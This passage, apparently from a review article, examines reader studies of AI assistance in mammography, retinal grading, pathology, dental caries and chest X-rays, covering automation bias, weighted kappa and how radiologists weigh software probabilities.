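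| When the shifted category appeared | Biased decisions, category only | Biased decisions, category and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reader's decision | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| After the reader's first answer | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

In the opinion piece *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane calls forming one's own reading first the easiest available protection against anchoring. The table gives little support for this, because readers who had already given an answer switched to a wrong one almost as often as other readers followed wrong advice from the start.

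The two rates are not exactly comparable, and the mismatch probably makes the first read look more protective than it was. A reader who sees the software's category first may agree with it by coincidence, because neighbouring BI-RADS categories are easy to confuse. The 36.1% therefore probably includes some decisions that the software did not influence. The software's influence is much clearer when a reader changes a recorded answer. Recording a first answer may still help measure how often the software changes decisions, even if it does not prevent bad changes.

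The rates with heatmaps are about half as high, but the heatmap session always came last. By then, the readers had seen every mammogram twice and worked through 200 suggestions, 60 of which the researchers had altered. They may have remembered difficult images or learned to distrust the software. A month between sessions makes individual images harder to remember, but readers would still remember that the software is often wrong.

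On mammograms with unaltered categories, readers' accuracy was 90.1% in the heatmap session, compared with 86.2% when they read alone. This suggests that they were still using at least some of the software's advice, although seeing the same images for a third time could also have improved their accuracy. Showing half of the readers the heatmaps in the second session and the other half in the third would have made it possible to separate the effect of the heatmaps from that of practice.

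Planting the errors may also have made the heatmaps look more useful than they would be in practice. If the heatmaps came from the network's original output, the researchers changed the category but not the heatmap, and a reader might have noticed a high category with a faint heatmap. When real software makes a mistake, the same network produces both, so they are more likely to agree.

The size of the reduction is also uncertain. The raw counts give odds ratios of about 0.38 for advice shown first and 0.41 for advice shown second, where 1 means no effect. The researchers' adjusted models gave 0.56 and 0.61, which are smaller reductions. An odds ratio of 0.56 would lower the starting rate of 36.1% to about 24%, rather than the 18% in the raw counts.

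The study provides little evidence about the effect of experience, because each experience group had only two readers. When the category came first and there was no heatmap, the least experienced pair followed 41.7% of the shifted categories and the most experienced pair followed 30.0%. Each pair made 60 such decisions, so the difference is only seven decisions and could easily reflect one person's habits. However, its direction matches the result of the larger experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

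### Real software errors and where readers look

Errors planted by researchers may not resemble the errors software makes. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used the actual output of Lunit's software. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpreted 60 cases without the software and again with it six weeks later. An eye tracker recorded where they looked. The software put a prompt on any region with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100.

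The researchers chose the cases so that the software was often wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and produced false-positive prompts for 14 of the 20 women without cancer.

On the 14 cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it. The typical reader found ten of these cancers without the software and five or six with it. On the 14 false-positive cases, in which the software wrongly marked a healthy woman, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the typical reader correctly cleared three women without the software and five or six with it.

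All the readers worked without the software first, so the order could again have affected the results. But remembering the cases should have helped them in the second round, and they still found fewer of the missed cancers. A more plausible alternative is that they had become generally less willing to recall women, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity even if the software had not misled anyone about a particular image.

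The eye-tracking data suggest that a general change in how readers approached the second round is not the whole explanation. When the software missed a cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second, compared with 0.47 without the software. On false-positive cases, the average fixation was shorter, at 0.54 seconds compared with 0.56. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes a passage from the paper reporting no change in fixation when the software was right. A general change should have affected those cases too.

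Press accounts disagree about which cases drew the shorter fixations. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports them for cancers that the software missed, as does Pesapane's opinion piece. The researchers' abstract reports them for false-positive cases, and Hall quotes the researchers describing "a quicker, more superficial review" of false-positive prompts. Readers therefore paused less often on missed cancers and more briefly on false-positive cases.

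These changes are very small compared with the drop in the number of cancers found. Cases without prompts took a median of 25 seconds to read, and over that time the drop in fixation rate amounts to less than one fixation. That alone seems unlikely to halve the number of cancers a reader finds. Some readers may have looked at the tumour, as they had in the first round, but decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. Averages over a whole case cannot show how often this happened.

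In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) found that radiologists using AI similarly searched less of the breast, and were more accurate. Twelve breast screening radiologists from ten institutions read 150 mammograms, half from women with cancer, with and without software that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100. With the software, they looked at the area containing the tumour for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, and their fixations covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%.

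The readers' average AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but neither change was statistically significant. Reading time stayed about the same. Readers first looked at the tumour after 3.4 seconds without the software and 3.8 seconds with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The marks seem to have affected how long readers examined the area rather than how quickly they found it.

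The two eye-tracking studies are compatible. Spending more time on the areas the software marks and less elsewhere is efficient if it marks the tumour, but takes attention away from the tumour if the software misses it. Gommers and colleagues did not deliberately fill their test with software errors, so their average mainly reflects cases where the software is useful and could hide a loss on the few cancers it missed. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, the researchers noted that directing readers' eyes in this way may raise concerns about automation bias.

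### Why no prompt can be worse than a wrong prompt

As in Skitka's flight simulator study, a person who sees a wrong prompt can check it, but has to do a full search to catch a missing one. The software is appealing largely because it seems to make that search less necessary.

Daily experience reinforces the difference. Readers get a lot of practice overruling false prompts, but they rarely have reason to doubt the software when it marks nothing, because an image without prompts is almost always normal.

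In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, this experience was misleading. If none of the 14 missed cancers had a prompt elsewhere in the image, 14 of the 20 cases without prompts were cancers. A reader who took the lack of prompts as a sign that a case was normal, as they reasonably might in a real programme, would have been wrong in most of those cases. The result shows that relying on the software in this way can lead readers to miss visible cancers, but it does not show that the readers trusted the software more than its usual performance justified.

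The false-positive prompts were also weaker warnings than their name suggests. One normal mammogram in the study had three prompts, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked an area for recall without the software, but only two did with it. Scores this low may have reassured them, which would have been sensible, because even among the Danish women with Lunit scores above about 81, fewer than one in five had cancer. The study counted these prompts as errors because they were above its threshold of 10, but readers could see the scores as well as the marks.

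This may explain why false-positive prompts improved the readers' specificity, while false-positive findings in the aneurysm study made inexperienced readers more suspicious. The British readers were also experienced, and the very experienced readers in the aneurysm study did not change their ratings of healthy scans. Experience seems to protect readers more from wrong marks than from missing ones.

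*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) provides more evidence that reassurance is the stronger influence. Two of three Swedish radiologists read each of 758 mammograms, first without Lunit's software and six weeks later with it. The software showed them scores, marked regions and a yes-or-no result based on a threshold of 40. Between the two sessions, 168 individual reads changed from positive to negative and six from negative to positive. Ordinary inconsistency between sessions is unlikely to produce such a one-sided pattern.

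Of the 168 positive reads that became negative, 111 were for healthy women and 57 were for women with cancer. The radiologists had originally rated nearly all of these cases 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion, and they rarely reversed a 4 or a 5. They were also more likely to change their minds about subtle signs, such as distorted or asymmetrical tissue, than about calcifications. The software's reassurance therefore had the most effect when the radiologists were already in doubt, which is also when a second opinion is most useful.

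Lowering the threshold would mean fewer missed cancers but more prompts. Taib and colleagues already used a low threshold, and readers took a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more prompts, compared with 25 seconds on cases with none. Cases with many prompts may be harder to read, but each prompt also takes time to check. If prompts became very common, readers might start to dismiss true prompts along with false ones.

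The Viennese radiologist Paola Clauser wrote the editorial published with the study. According to Hall, she warned that even experienced radiologists who are used to good software may overlook a change in its performance after an update to the software or the mammography machine. She recommended that each institution regularly test its system on a separate set of images that represents its own population. Individual readers would struggle to notice a rise in missed cancers, because it produces no extra prompts.

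### How the choice of cases changes the size of the effect

The experiments described here contain far more cancers and software errors than real screening does. This lets researchers study rare events with few readers, but it affects the results in several ways.

A high share of cancers changes how people read mammograms, even without software. Half of the women in the Swedish study had cancer. When the hospital's radiologists read the same mammograms during routine screening, their sensitivity after the consensus discussion was 61% and their specificity was 98%. In the experiment, readers without the software had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 67%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues believe the readers gradually noticed how common cancer was and became more willing to recall women. The readers also had no earlier mammograms for comparison, which may have made harmless tissue look more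 suspicious.

With the software, sensitivity fell to 75% and specificity rose to 86%. Readers missed a net 23 more of the 379 cancers, but they also read more like radiologists in a real programme. Among 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, these changes would mean about four more missed cancers and about 1,860 fewer healthy women recalled. A real programme should not expect either figure, because its readers do not start by recalling a third of healthy women.

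The same problem probably affects the results of Taib and colleagues. Two-thirds of their cases were cancers, and without the software the typical reader would have recalled 11 of the 14 healthy women in the false-positive group. Readers this willing to recall would also find more of the cancers that the software missed. In routine screening, readers might find fewer than 71% of those cancers without the software, so there would be fewer that the software could cause them to miss.

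The share of software errors affects the overall result even more directly. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, the software missed 35% of the cancers. If readers' sensitivity for those cancers fell by an average of 32 percentage points, their overall sensitivity would fall by about 11 points, unless they also found more of the cancers the software marked. To break even, they would need to gain about 17 points on the marked cancers. If the software missed only 5% of cancers, close to what Transpara missed in its FDA test at a specificity of 80%, the same 32-point loss would lower overall sensitivity by only 1.6 points, and a gain of 1.7 points on the marked cancers would offset it.

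A similar calculation could reverse the conclusion from Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. Suppose the inexperienced readers would have chosen the right category 65% of the time without suggestions. They averaged 62% when 30% of the suggestions were wrong, so the suggestions would have lowered their accuracy. If only 5% had been wrong and the readers had responded the same way, they would have averaged 77%. Sánchez notes that the experiment's error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use and that the readings had no consequences for patients.

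Planted errors can also exaggerate the harm from each mistake. Researchers can attach a wrong category to an easy image that most radiologists would otherwise read correctly, whereas real software tends to make more mistakes on difficult images, which the reader might have misread anyway. Taib and colleagues avoided this problem by using real errors, but they still selected the cases. If they favoured cancers that a careful reader could see, the loss of accuracy would be larger than for the software's missed cancers in general.

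Other differences could make each error more harmful in practice. A reader who notices that nearly a third of suggestions are wrong may become more careful, while one who has seen hundreds of correct results may not. Readers also miss a larger share of cases as disease becomes rarer, as Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology, points out in an editorial quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025). An experiment in which half of the images show cancer cannot reproduce this loss of vigilance, whether or not readers use software.

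Measuring the harm directly in a screening programme would take a very large number of women. If 60 of every 10,000 women screened had cancer and the software missed 5% of those cancers, it would give only three false-negative suggestions per 10,000 women. Collecting 14, the number Taib and colleagues used, would require screening about 47,000 women. Researchers would also need to know what the same readers would have decided without the software.

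## Reader studies of assisted severity grading

Dratsch and colleagues counted every wrong BI-RADS category as an error, whether or not it would have changed the woman's care. The same problem arises in severity grading, where a wrong grade may make no difference to the patient or may change whether they see a specialist. A study of assisted grading therefore has to measure both how close the grades are to the correct ones and how many patients are wrongly placed above or below the referral threshold.

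### When one step matters

Diabetic eye programmes commonly refer patients graded moderate or worse. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* uses the same rule. Under this rule, calling a healthy eye "mild" and calling a moderate eye "mild" are both one-step errors, but the first does not affect referral, while the second causes the patient to miss one. Calling a proliferative eye "moderate" is a two-step error, yet the patient is still referred, though perhaps less urgently than necessary.

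Referring every patient graded moderate or worse leaves some margin for error in the worst cases, because a patient with severe disease who is graded one step too low is still referred. In a Thai screening programme, regional graders using this rule would have caught 91.7% of patients with severe or proliferative disease, according to *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018). They must have graded the other 8.3% at least two steps too low. The deep learning software would have caught 99.0%.

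There is no such margin between mild and moderate, where the changes can be subtle. *Grading Diabetic Retinopathy Using Comparative Assessment* notes that graders, especially inexperienced ones, vary most on subtle or borderline images.

Dentists face a similar boundary when deciding whether to monitor tooth decay or fill it. Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, had an expert panel stage decay on X-rays and choose a treatment. The panel chose monitoring for 91% of lesions confined to the enamel, but a filling for 67% of those that had reached the outer dentine, the layer beneath. Grading a lesion one stage too high or too low at this boundary can mean an unnecessary filling or a delayed one.

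### Weighted kappa

Cohen's kappa measures how well two sets of grades agree beyond what chance would produce. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Weighted kappa also takes the size of each disagreement into account:

weighted kappa = 1 − (total penalty observed ÷ total penalty expected by chance).

With linear weights, the penalty for a disagreement is the number of steps between the two grades. With quadratic weights, it is the square of that number, so a two-step disagreement counts four times as much as a one-step disagreement. The penalty expected by chance is the average penalty if the grades in each set were shuffled at random among the patients.

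In an invented example, a reader grades 100 patients, of whom 60 have no retinopathy, 15 have mild retinopathy, 15 moderate, 5 severe and 5 proliferative. The programme refers patients with moderate disease or worse.

| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| No retinopathy graded as mild | 10 | 2 |
| Moderate graded as mild | 5 | 7 |
| Proliferative graded as moderate | 4 | 0 |
| Exactly right | 81 | 91 |
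| Quadratic kappa | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Referred, out of 25 who should be | 20 | 18 |

Without software, the quadratic penalties are 10 for the first kind of error, 5 for the second and 16 for the third, or 31 in total. The total expected by chance is about 224, so kappa is 1 − 31/224, or 0.86. With software, the total falls to 9 and the total expected by chance is about 261, so kappa rises to 0.97, even though two more patients miss a referral they need.

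Linear weights would give 0.78 and 0.92 for the same grades, so a linear kappa from one study is not comparable with a quadratic kappa from another.

Kappa also ignores the direction of errors. *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018) reports that Google's retinal software reached a kappa of 0.84 against a specialist panel, while individual ophthalmologists ranged from 0.80 to 0.84. But *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017) reports an overgrading rate of 20.4% and an undergrading rate of 1.2% for the software, compared with 7.3% and 11.4% for ophthalmologists. A reader who follows such software will tend to refer more people.

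### Predicted grades for retinal readers

Google's researchers then tested how this kind of software affects readers. Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, had ten ophthalmologists grade 1,796 retinal images from 1,612 people with diabetes on the five-step scale. Five were general ophthalmologists, four were retina specialists and one was a retina fellow. The readers worked without help, with a histogram of the software's scores for the five grades, or with the histogram and a heatmap. Each reader saw each image only once, under one of these conditions, according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *Google Finds that AI Can Improve Ophthalmologist's Accuracy*. Readers therefore could not do better with software just by remembering an image, unlike in several of the mammography experiments.

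| Condition | Sensitivity for moderate or worse (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 79.4% (72.3–86.5) | 96.6% (95.9–97.4) |
| Histogram | 87.5% (85.1–89.9) | 96.1% (95.5–96.7) |
| Histogram and heatmap | 88.7% (84.9–92.5) | 95.5% (94.8–96.1) |

Among 1,000 people, 100 of whom have moderate disease or worse, the histogram would lead to about eight more correct referrals and four or five more unnecessary ones. Adding the heatmap would lead to one more correct referral and five more unnecessary ones. Sayres and colleagues conclude that sensitivity rose without a corresponding drop in specificity. That fairly describes the histogram's effect, but the case for the heatmap is weaker.

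The histogram and heatmap together improved accuracy on eyes with retinopathy but reduced it on eyes without (P = 0.006). The reduction affected the largest group, since about 70% of the images showed no retinopathy, according to Modern Retina's *Image-reading accuracy Increases with deep-learning DR algorithms* (2019). The heatmap may have reduced accuracy by making harmless features look like lesions.

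*Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) gives more detail about the diseased eyes. It is an abstract of an earlier version with nine readers and 1,804 images. Readers chose the exact grade for 47.5% of diseased eyes without help, 56.9% with the histogram and 61.5% with the heatmap as well. Assistance helped at every level of disease, including severe and proliferative. The heatmap added most when the software's prediction for a diseased eye was uncertain, when the image was poor, or when proliferative disease had features that readers often missed, such as laser scars.

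General ophthalmologists had more room to improve than retina specialists. Chief Healthcare Executive reports an unassisted accuracy of 46.3% for general ophthalmologists, compared with 57.9% for the software and 62.3% for retina specialists. These figures almost certainly refer only to diseased eyes, because labeling every image healthy would have been correct for about 70% of the full set. With assistance, general ophthalmologists matched the software, while retina specialists surpassed it.

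Clinicians can sometimes grade more accurately than the software by considering the grade it scores second-highest. Sayres and Krause describe an eye with moderate retinopathy that two of three unassisted ophthalmologists graded as healthy. The software also scored "no retinopathy" highest, but it gave some weight to "moderate". All three ophthalmologists who saw the histogram of the software's scores graded the eye correctly. A display with only the top grade would have supported the wrong answer. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

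Modern Retina reports that readers also took longer with each added aid, whether or not the eye was diseased, and did not know beforehand that the researchers were timing them. Nale (2018), reporting on the nine-reader version, puts the increase at 10 to 30 seconds per image. For someone who grades 200 images a day, that would add 33 to 100 minutes. Readers became faster as the experiment went on, most of all with the heatmap, so part of the delay may come from learning an unfamiliar display.

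Readers in a newer experiment were both faster and more accurate when the software marked the regions behind its answer. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, had six ophthalmologists decide whether images showed any retinopathy, even mild. Each task had 20 healthy, 20 mild and 20 moderate eyes, chosen so that the software was right on 75%. The readers were right on 61.1% of images without help, 75.8% when they saw the software's answer and its confidence, and 78.6% when they also saw boxes around the regions that counted most towards that answer. Their average time per image was 15.2 seconds without help, 15.9 with the answer and confidence, and 11.7 with the boxes added. Practice may explain some of the gain in speed if the readers did the tasks in their numbered order, with the boxes last.

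With the boxes, accuracy rose from 56.7% to 81.7% on healthy eyes and from 48.3% to 73.3% on eyes with mild disease, but did not change significantly on eyes with moderate disease. A programme that refers patients from moderate disease upward would refer neither healthy nor mild eyes, so the boxes would mostly help in deciding whom to monitor more closely.

Djoumessi and colleagues found no significant harm when the software was wrong, which seems to conflict with the experiments on wrong advice in mammography. But the software was wrong on only 15 images in each task, which gave 90 readings across six readers, so the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of accuracy. Three of the readers were also co-authors who had marked lesions on images to test the software's explanations, so they may have been better prepared for its mistakes than ordinary users.

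Most other retinal studies from 2025 and 2026 look at software that takes over part of the reading. Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, tested software as the first reader in a double-reading process with 6,904 photographs. In *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, software sorted the images and left ophthalmologists only 7% to 8% of them to review for diabetic retinopathy. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* checked only yes-or-no answers because some products do not provide a consistent severity grade. The experiment by Sayres and colleagues therefore remains unusually direct evidence on assisted grading across all five steps, although its software dates from 2018 or earlier.

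### Less help on the hardest cases

*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) shows how readers responded to the AI's stated confidence, which the results from Sayres and colleagues do not. The study used biopsy slides rather than screening images. Eight pathologists graded 115 slides from the larynx as no dysplasia, low-grade dysplasia, high-grade dysplasia or invasive carcinoma. Dysplasia is abnormal tissue that can turn into cancer.

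Each pathologist graded the slides with and without the software, in random order and at least two weeks apart. The software showed a predicted grade, an optional heatmap, and a confidence percentage labelled "high" or "low". This confidence was the difference between the percentages the software assigned to the two most likely grades. If it assigned 50% to high-grade dysplasia and 40% to carcinoma, its confidence would be 10%, but this would not mean the predicted grade had a 10% chance of being right.

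| Software's confidence | Linear kappa without software | Linear kappa with software |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.731 | 0.809 |
| Low | 0.522 | 0.533 |

These kappas compare the pathologists' grades with reference grades that two experts had agreed on. Assistance improved agreement on the high-confidence slides (P = 0.018) but made no significant difference on the low-confidence ones (P = 0.342). The low-confidence slides were also much harder for the pathologists working alone, so assistance helped most on the easier slides. The confidence label was still informative because it identified slides that deserved a closer look or a second opinion.

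The Thai study found a similar weakness in retinal software. When the software's highest score for any grade was below 0.7, its specificity was much lower than the regional graders'.

Agreement on the low-confidence slides can also stay the same when gains and losses cancel out. The most serious losses were missed carcinomas. The slides included 39 carcinomas, which gave 312 readings with the software. Sensitivity for carcinoma rose from 82.7% to 88.8%, so misses fell from about 54 to 35. But in 19 of those 35, the software had also missed the cancer. These 19 readings involved six slides, all with low confidence, and in five of them the pathologist had correctly identified the carcinoma without the software.

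The size of the error also mattered. Two less experienced pathologists missed carcinomas when they followed predictions of low-grade dysplasia or normal tissue, which are two or three steps below carcinoma. Two head and neck specialists also missed carcinomas, but both chose high-grade dysplasia, which is only one step below and still a serious finding. One of them accepted a high-grade prediction, and the other rejected a low-grade one.

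Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues conclude that the less experienced pathologists did not take the low confidence into account, despite a video tutorial and a written guide. They suggest making low confidence harder to overlook, for example with a pop-up alert, but did not test one. Their conclusion about experience is based on only a few readings by a few people, though it fits the results for inexperienced readers in mammography.

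In most of the other missed carcinomas, the pathologist overruled the software's correct prediction of cancer, which was usually made with high confidence, and chose high-grade dysplasia. Overall, the pathologists disagreed with the software in 32% of readings, but they corrected a software error in only about 30% of those disagreements. Many of the other disagreements were over whether tissue was normal or had low-grade dysplasia, a distinction with little clinical importance.

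### Readers move towards the software's errors

The software in the tooth decay study had the opposite tendency to Google's retinal software. It rarely marked a healthy surface but missed almost half of the lesions (sensitivity 55%, specificity 99%). It marked suspected lesions without grading them, so the readers had to choose the stage themselves.

Six final-year dental students, six general dentists and six dental radiologists graded 369 tooth surfaces on 25 X-rays. The possible grades were no decay, decay in the enamel, decay in the outer dentine and deeper decay. The readers graded the surfaces first without the software and then, at least four weeks later, with it.

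| | Quadratic kappa, alone → with software | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.59 → 0.66 | 59% → 60% | 95% → 97% |
| General dentists | 0.71 → 0.71 | 72% → 64% | 92% → 97% |
| Dental radiologists | 0.75 → 0.73 | 78% → 70% | 91% → 94% |

Sensitivity and specificity here refer to finding decay at any stage. To measure stage accuracy, the researchers estimated the odds of a grade closer to the expert panel's. These odds rose by 21% for students (P = 0.04). The estimated changes for dentists (a 10% rise) and radiologists (a 13% fall) were not statistically significant. With only six people in each group, the study had limited power to detect a real change among dentists or radiologists.

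The dentists' kappa was unchanged even though their decisions shifted a lot. With the software, the average dentist found about 12 fewer of the 152 decayed surfaces and wrongly marked about 11 fewer of the 217 sound ones. These changes nearly cancelled out in kappa, but they have different consequences. Missing a lesion in the enamel usually means missing a chance to monitor it, while a false finding could lead to unnecessary treatment.

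This resembles the Swedish mammography experiment, in which readers also became less likely to call an image abnormal with software. Here too, some of the change may have come from repetition. But the dentists and radiologists moved towards the software's pattern of few false alarms and many missed lesions. Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues attribute the shift to anchoring and readers' trust in unmarked surfaces. Google's retinal software, which tended to grade too high, had instead made readers more sensitive.

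With the software, readers also became more confident in both their correct and incorrect grades. Without it, all three groups had been more confident in their correct grades than in their incorrect ones. This gap narrowed among students and general dentists, so their confidence became less useful for identifying grades that needed checking. The gap remained clearer among radiologists. Repeating the task may have raised everyone's confidence, but that less easily explains the increase for incorrect grades.

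Assistance raised readers' confidence in the experiment by Sayres and colleagues, but Djoumessi and colleagues found no significant change in confidence, even though accuracy improved. A programme that sends images to a senior grader when readers are unsure should therefore check whether readers still express doubt about the images they misgrade once they start using the software.

### Better grading or shared dependence

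Readers who use the same software can make the same mistakes, so better agreement between them is evidence of better grading only if they also agree more with an independent reference.

In the pathology study, average linear kappa between pairs of pathologists rose from 0.616 to 0.736 with assistance. Their average agreement with the expert reference started close to the software's, which was 0.675, and rose less, to 0.73.

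Readers who err independently would normally agree with one another less than they agree with the reference. For example, two readers who are each right on 80% of images and err independently are both right on 64% and make the same mistake on at most 4%, so they agree with each other on at most 68%. Kappa should behave in roughly the same way. With software, however, the pathologists agreed with one another as closely as they agreed with the reference. Difficult slides can mislead several people without any software, but agreement between readers rose much more than agreement with the reference, which suggests that the readers also came to share some of the software's errors.

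The assisted pathologists agreed with the reference better than the software did alone, so copying the software cannot explain their whole improvement. The same is true of the retina specialists in the experiment by Sayres and colleagues, who also did better than the software. The evidence is less clear for the general ophthalmologists, who only matched the software and could have done so by adopting its top grade.

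The reference may not be fully independent either. The larynx software was trained on slides from the hospital that also supplied the test slides. Some of the pathologists' improvement could therefore reflect that hospital's way of grading borderline tissue, which other experts might grade differently.

Graders can also pick up shared errors from a person. In *Intergrader Agreement on Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy Severity*, two retina fellows graded images of 50 eyes, and a senior specialist resolved their disagreements each week. After eight meetings, their kappa on the five-step scale was 0.91, without any software. The fellows may have become better graders or learned to grade like that specialist.

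In programmes with double reading, if software leads both readers to grade a moderate eye as "mild", the error may never reach arbitration, and the patient misses a referral. Researchers could measure this risk by reporting how often pairs of readers agree, with and without assistance, on the images the software gets wrong. If assistance increases agreement on those images but not accuracy, the readers are repeating the software's mistakes.

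## Experiments that measure how much weight readers give a score

Researchers can measure how much a score influences a reader by recording the reader's judgement before and after the score appears. To decide whether the reader revised too little or too much, they also need to know how much the reader should have revised, which depends on how informative the score is and how much of the evidence behind the score the reader had already used.

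Researchers have to compromise on how long to wait between the two recordings, because a reader may defend an answer given moments ago, but weeks later may see the image differently for reasons unrelated to the software.

### Chest X-rays with and without a probability

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. The X-rays were not screening images. For each possible finding, the radiologists set a slider to the probability that it was present and decided whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Because they answered in probabilities, the weight they gave a score can be measured. They saw the X-ray alone, or with the patient's clinical history, the software's probabilities, or both. The main analysis covers two broad findings: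 cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

The researchers used three designs to deal with the timing problem. In one, 159 radiologists never saw the same patient twice. In another, 33 radiologists read every patient's images under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. In the third, the remaining 35 radiologists read 50 patients' images first without the software and then with it. The order of the readings had no detectable effect on accuracy.

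Accuracy here means agreement with five experienced chest radiologists. A finding counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%. By this standard, the software had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists in the experiment.

Seeing the software's probabilities reduced the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the software's by 18%, but it did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. The clinical history, which the software did not use, reduced their average error by 4%.

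Gains and losses cancel out in the average. The software helped when it gave a finding a probability below 20% and did harm when the probability was in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who had been uncertain and harmed those who had been confident that a finding was absent.

### A quarter of the proper weight

Agarwal and colleagues described the radiologists' revisions with an extended version of the rule for combining evidence:

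final odds = (likelihood ratio of the score)^b × (reader's own odds)^d.

A reader who weighs both pieces of evidence correctly has a b and a d of 1. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave the score much less weight than their own judgement, which is called automation neglect. With a weight of 0.26, the likelihood ratio of 9 from the earlier breast screening example has the effect of a ratio of only 1.8.

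Giving the score too little weight cannot by itself explain why the software sometimes did harm, because a reader who moves in the right direction, but not far enough, still ends up closer to the estimate that the evidence supports. In the best-fitting model, radiologists also wrongly treated the score as independent of what they had already seen, although both came from the same X-ray.

This can move a reader's estimate the wrong way, as an invented example shows. Suppose a finding is present in 10% of patients, and the software gives one patient a probability of 30%. Taken alone, that score is a reason for concern. But suppose the reader has already noticed a cloudy patch on the X-ray and put the chance at 60%, and the software usually gives X-rays with such a patch about 70%. A score of 30% is low for such an X-ray, so the reader should lower the estimate. A reader who treats the score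 as separate evidence, and applies the weights found in the experiment, will instead raise the estimate to about 67%.

The radiologists' average estimates followed this pattern. When the software reported a probability between 20% and 60%, they gave higher estimates with the software than without it, whereas correct weighting would have lowered their estimates.

Agarwal and colleagues also grouped the readings by how the correct revision compared with the revision that would be correct if the score were independent evidence.

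| Correct revision, compared with one that assumes independence | Share of readings | Observed change in error | Change with ideal weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction, at least as large | 25.1% | −9.5 points | −20.8 points |
| Same direction, but smaller | 52.4% | +3.2 points | −1.0 point |
| Opposite direction | 22.5% | +4.2 points | −8.5 points |

The observed changes, weighted by their shares, add up to almost zero. The ideal changes add up to a reduction of nearly 8 points, about a third of the radiologists' average error of 22 points. The software's output therefore contained a lot of useful information that the radiologists did not use.

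The finding that readers neglect the score is more certain than the weight of 0.26. A version of the model that also accounted for the other findings on the same X-ray gave a weight of 0.53, although it fitted the data less well. In all three versions tested, readers gave the score less weight than their own judgement. The preferred model predicts the direction of the three observed changes better than their size. For the first group, it predicts that error falls by 1.8 points, compared with the 9.5 observed.

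Lack of effort or unfamiliarity with the software is unlikely to explain this result. Before they started, the radiologists saw 50 example X-rays with the software's output and had to answer questions about the instructions correctly. Some could earn a bonus for accuracy, but the bonus did not significantly change the software's effect.

### Why experience predicts so little

Some readers may gain while others lose, even in an experiment with no average benefit. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) examined this for 140 radiologists and 15 findings in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*. They used data from the same experiment, so their results are not independent confirmation. They measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the experts' average, on a scale from 0 to 100.

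Across all findings, the software's effect ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better, depending on the radiologist. Without the software, radiologists' errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The effect varied more when radiologists judged whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better.

Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not reliably predict which radiologists would benefit. When Yu and colleagues combined all three to predict improvement, the radiologists expected to gain less improved by 0.09 points and those expected to gain more improved by 0.07. Each figure's uncertainty interval was about −0.2 to 0.4, so the analysis could have missed a modest effect of experience.

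Radiologists' accuracy without the software was also a poor predictor of how much it helped them, once Yu and colleagues accounted for regression to the mean. A radiologist who happens to do badly on a set of X-rays will probably do better on the same set next time, with or without software. Measuring skill and benefit from the same readings therefore makes weak readers seem to gain the most, and in these data it produced a strong but false relationship. When the researchers measured skill on some patients and benefit on others, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. Radiologists who were more accurate without the software generally remained more accurate with it.

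How well readers know their own ability may matter more than the ability itself. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Daniel Martin in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy better gained more from the software.

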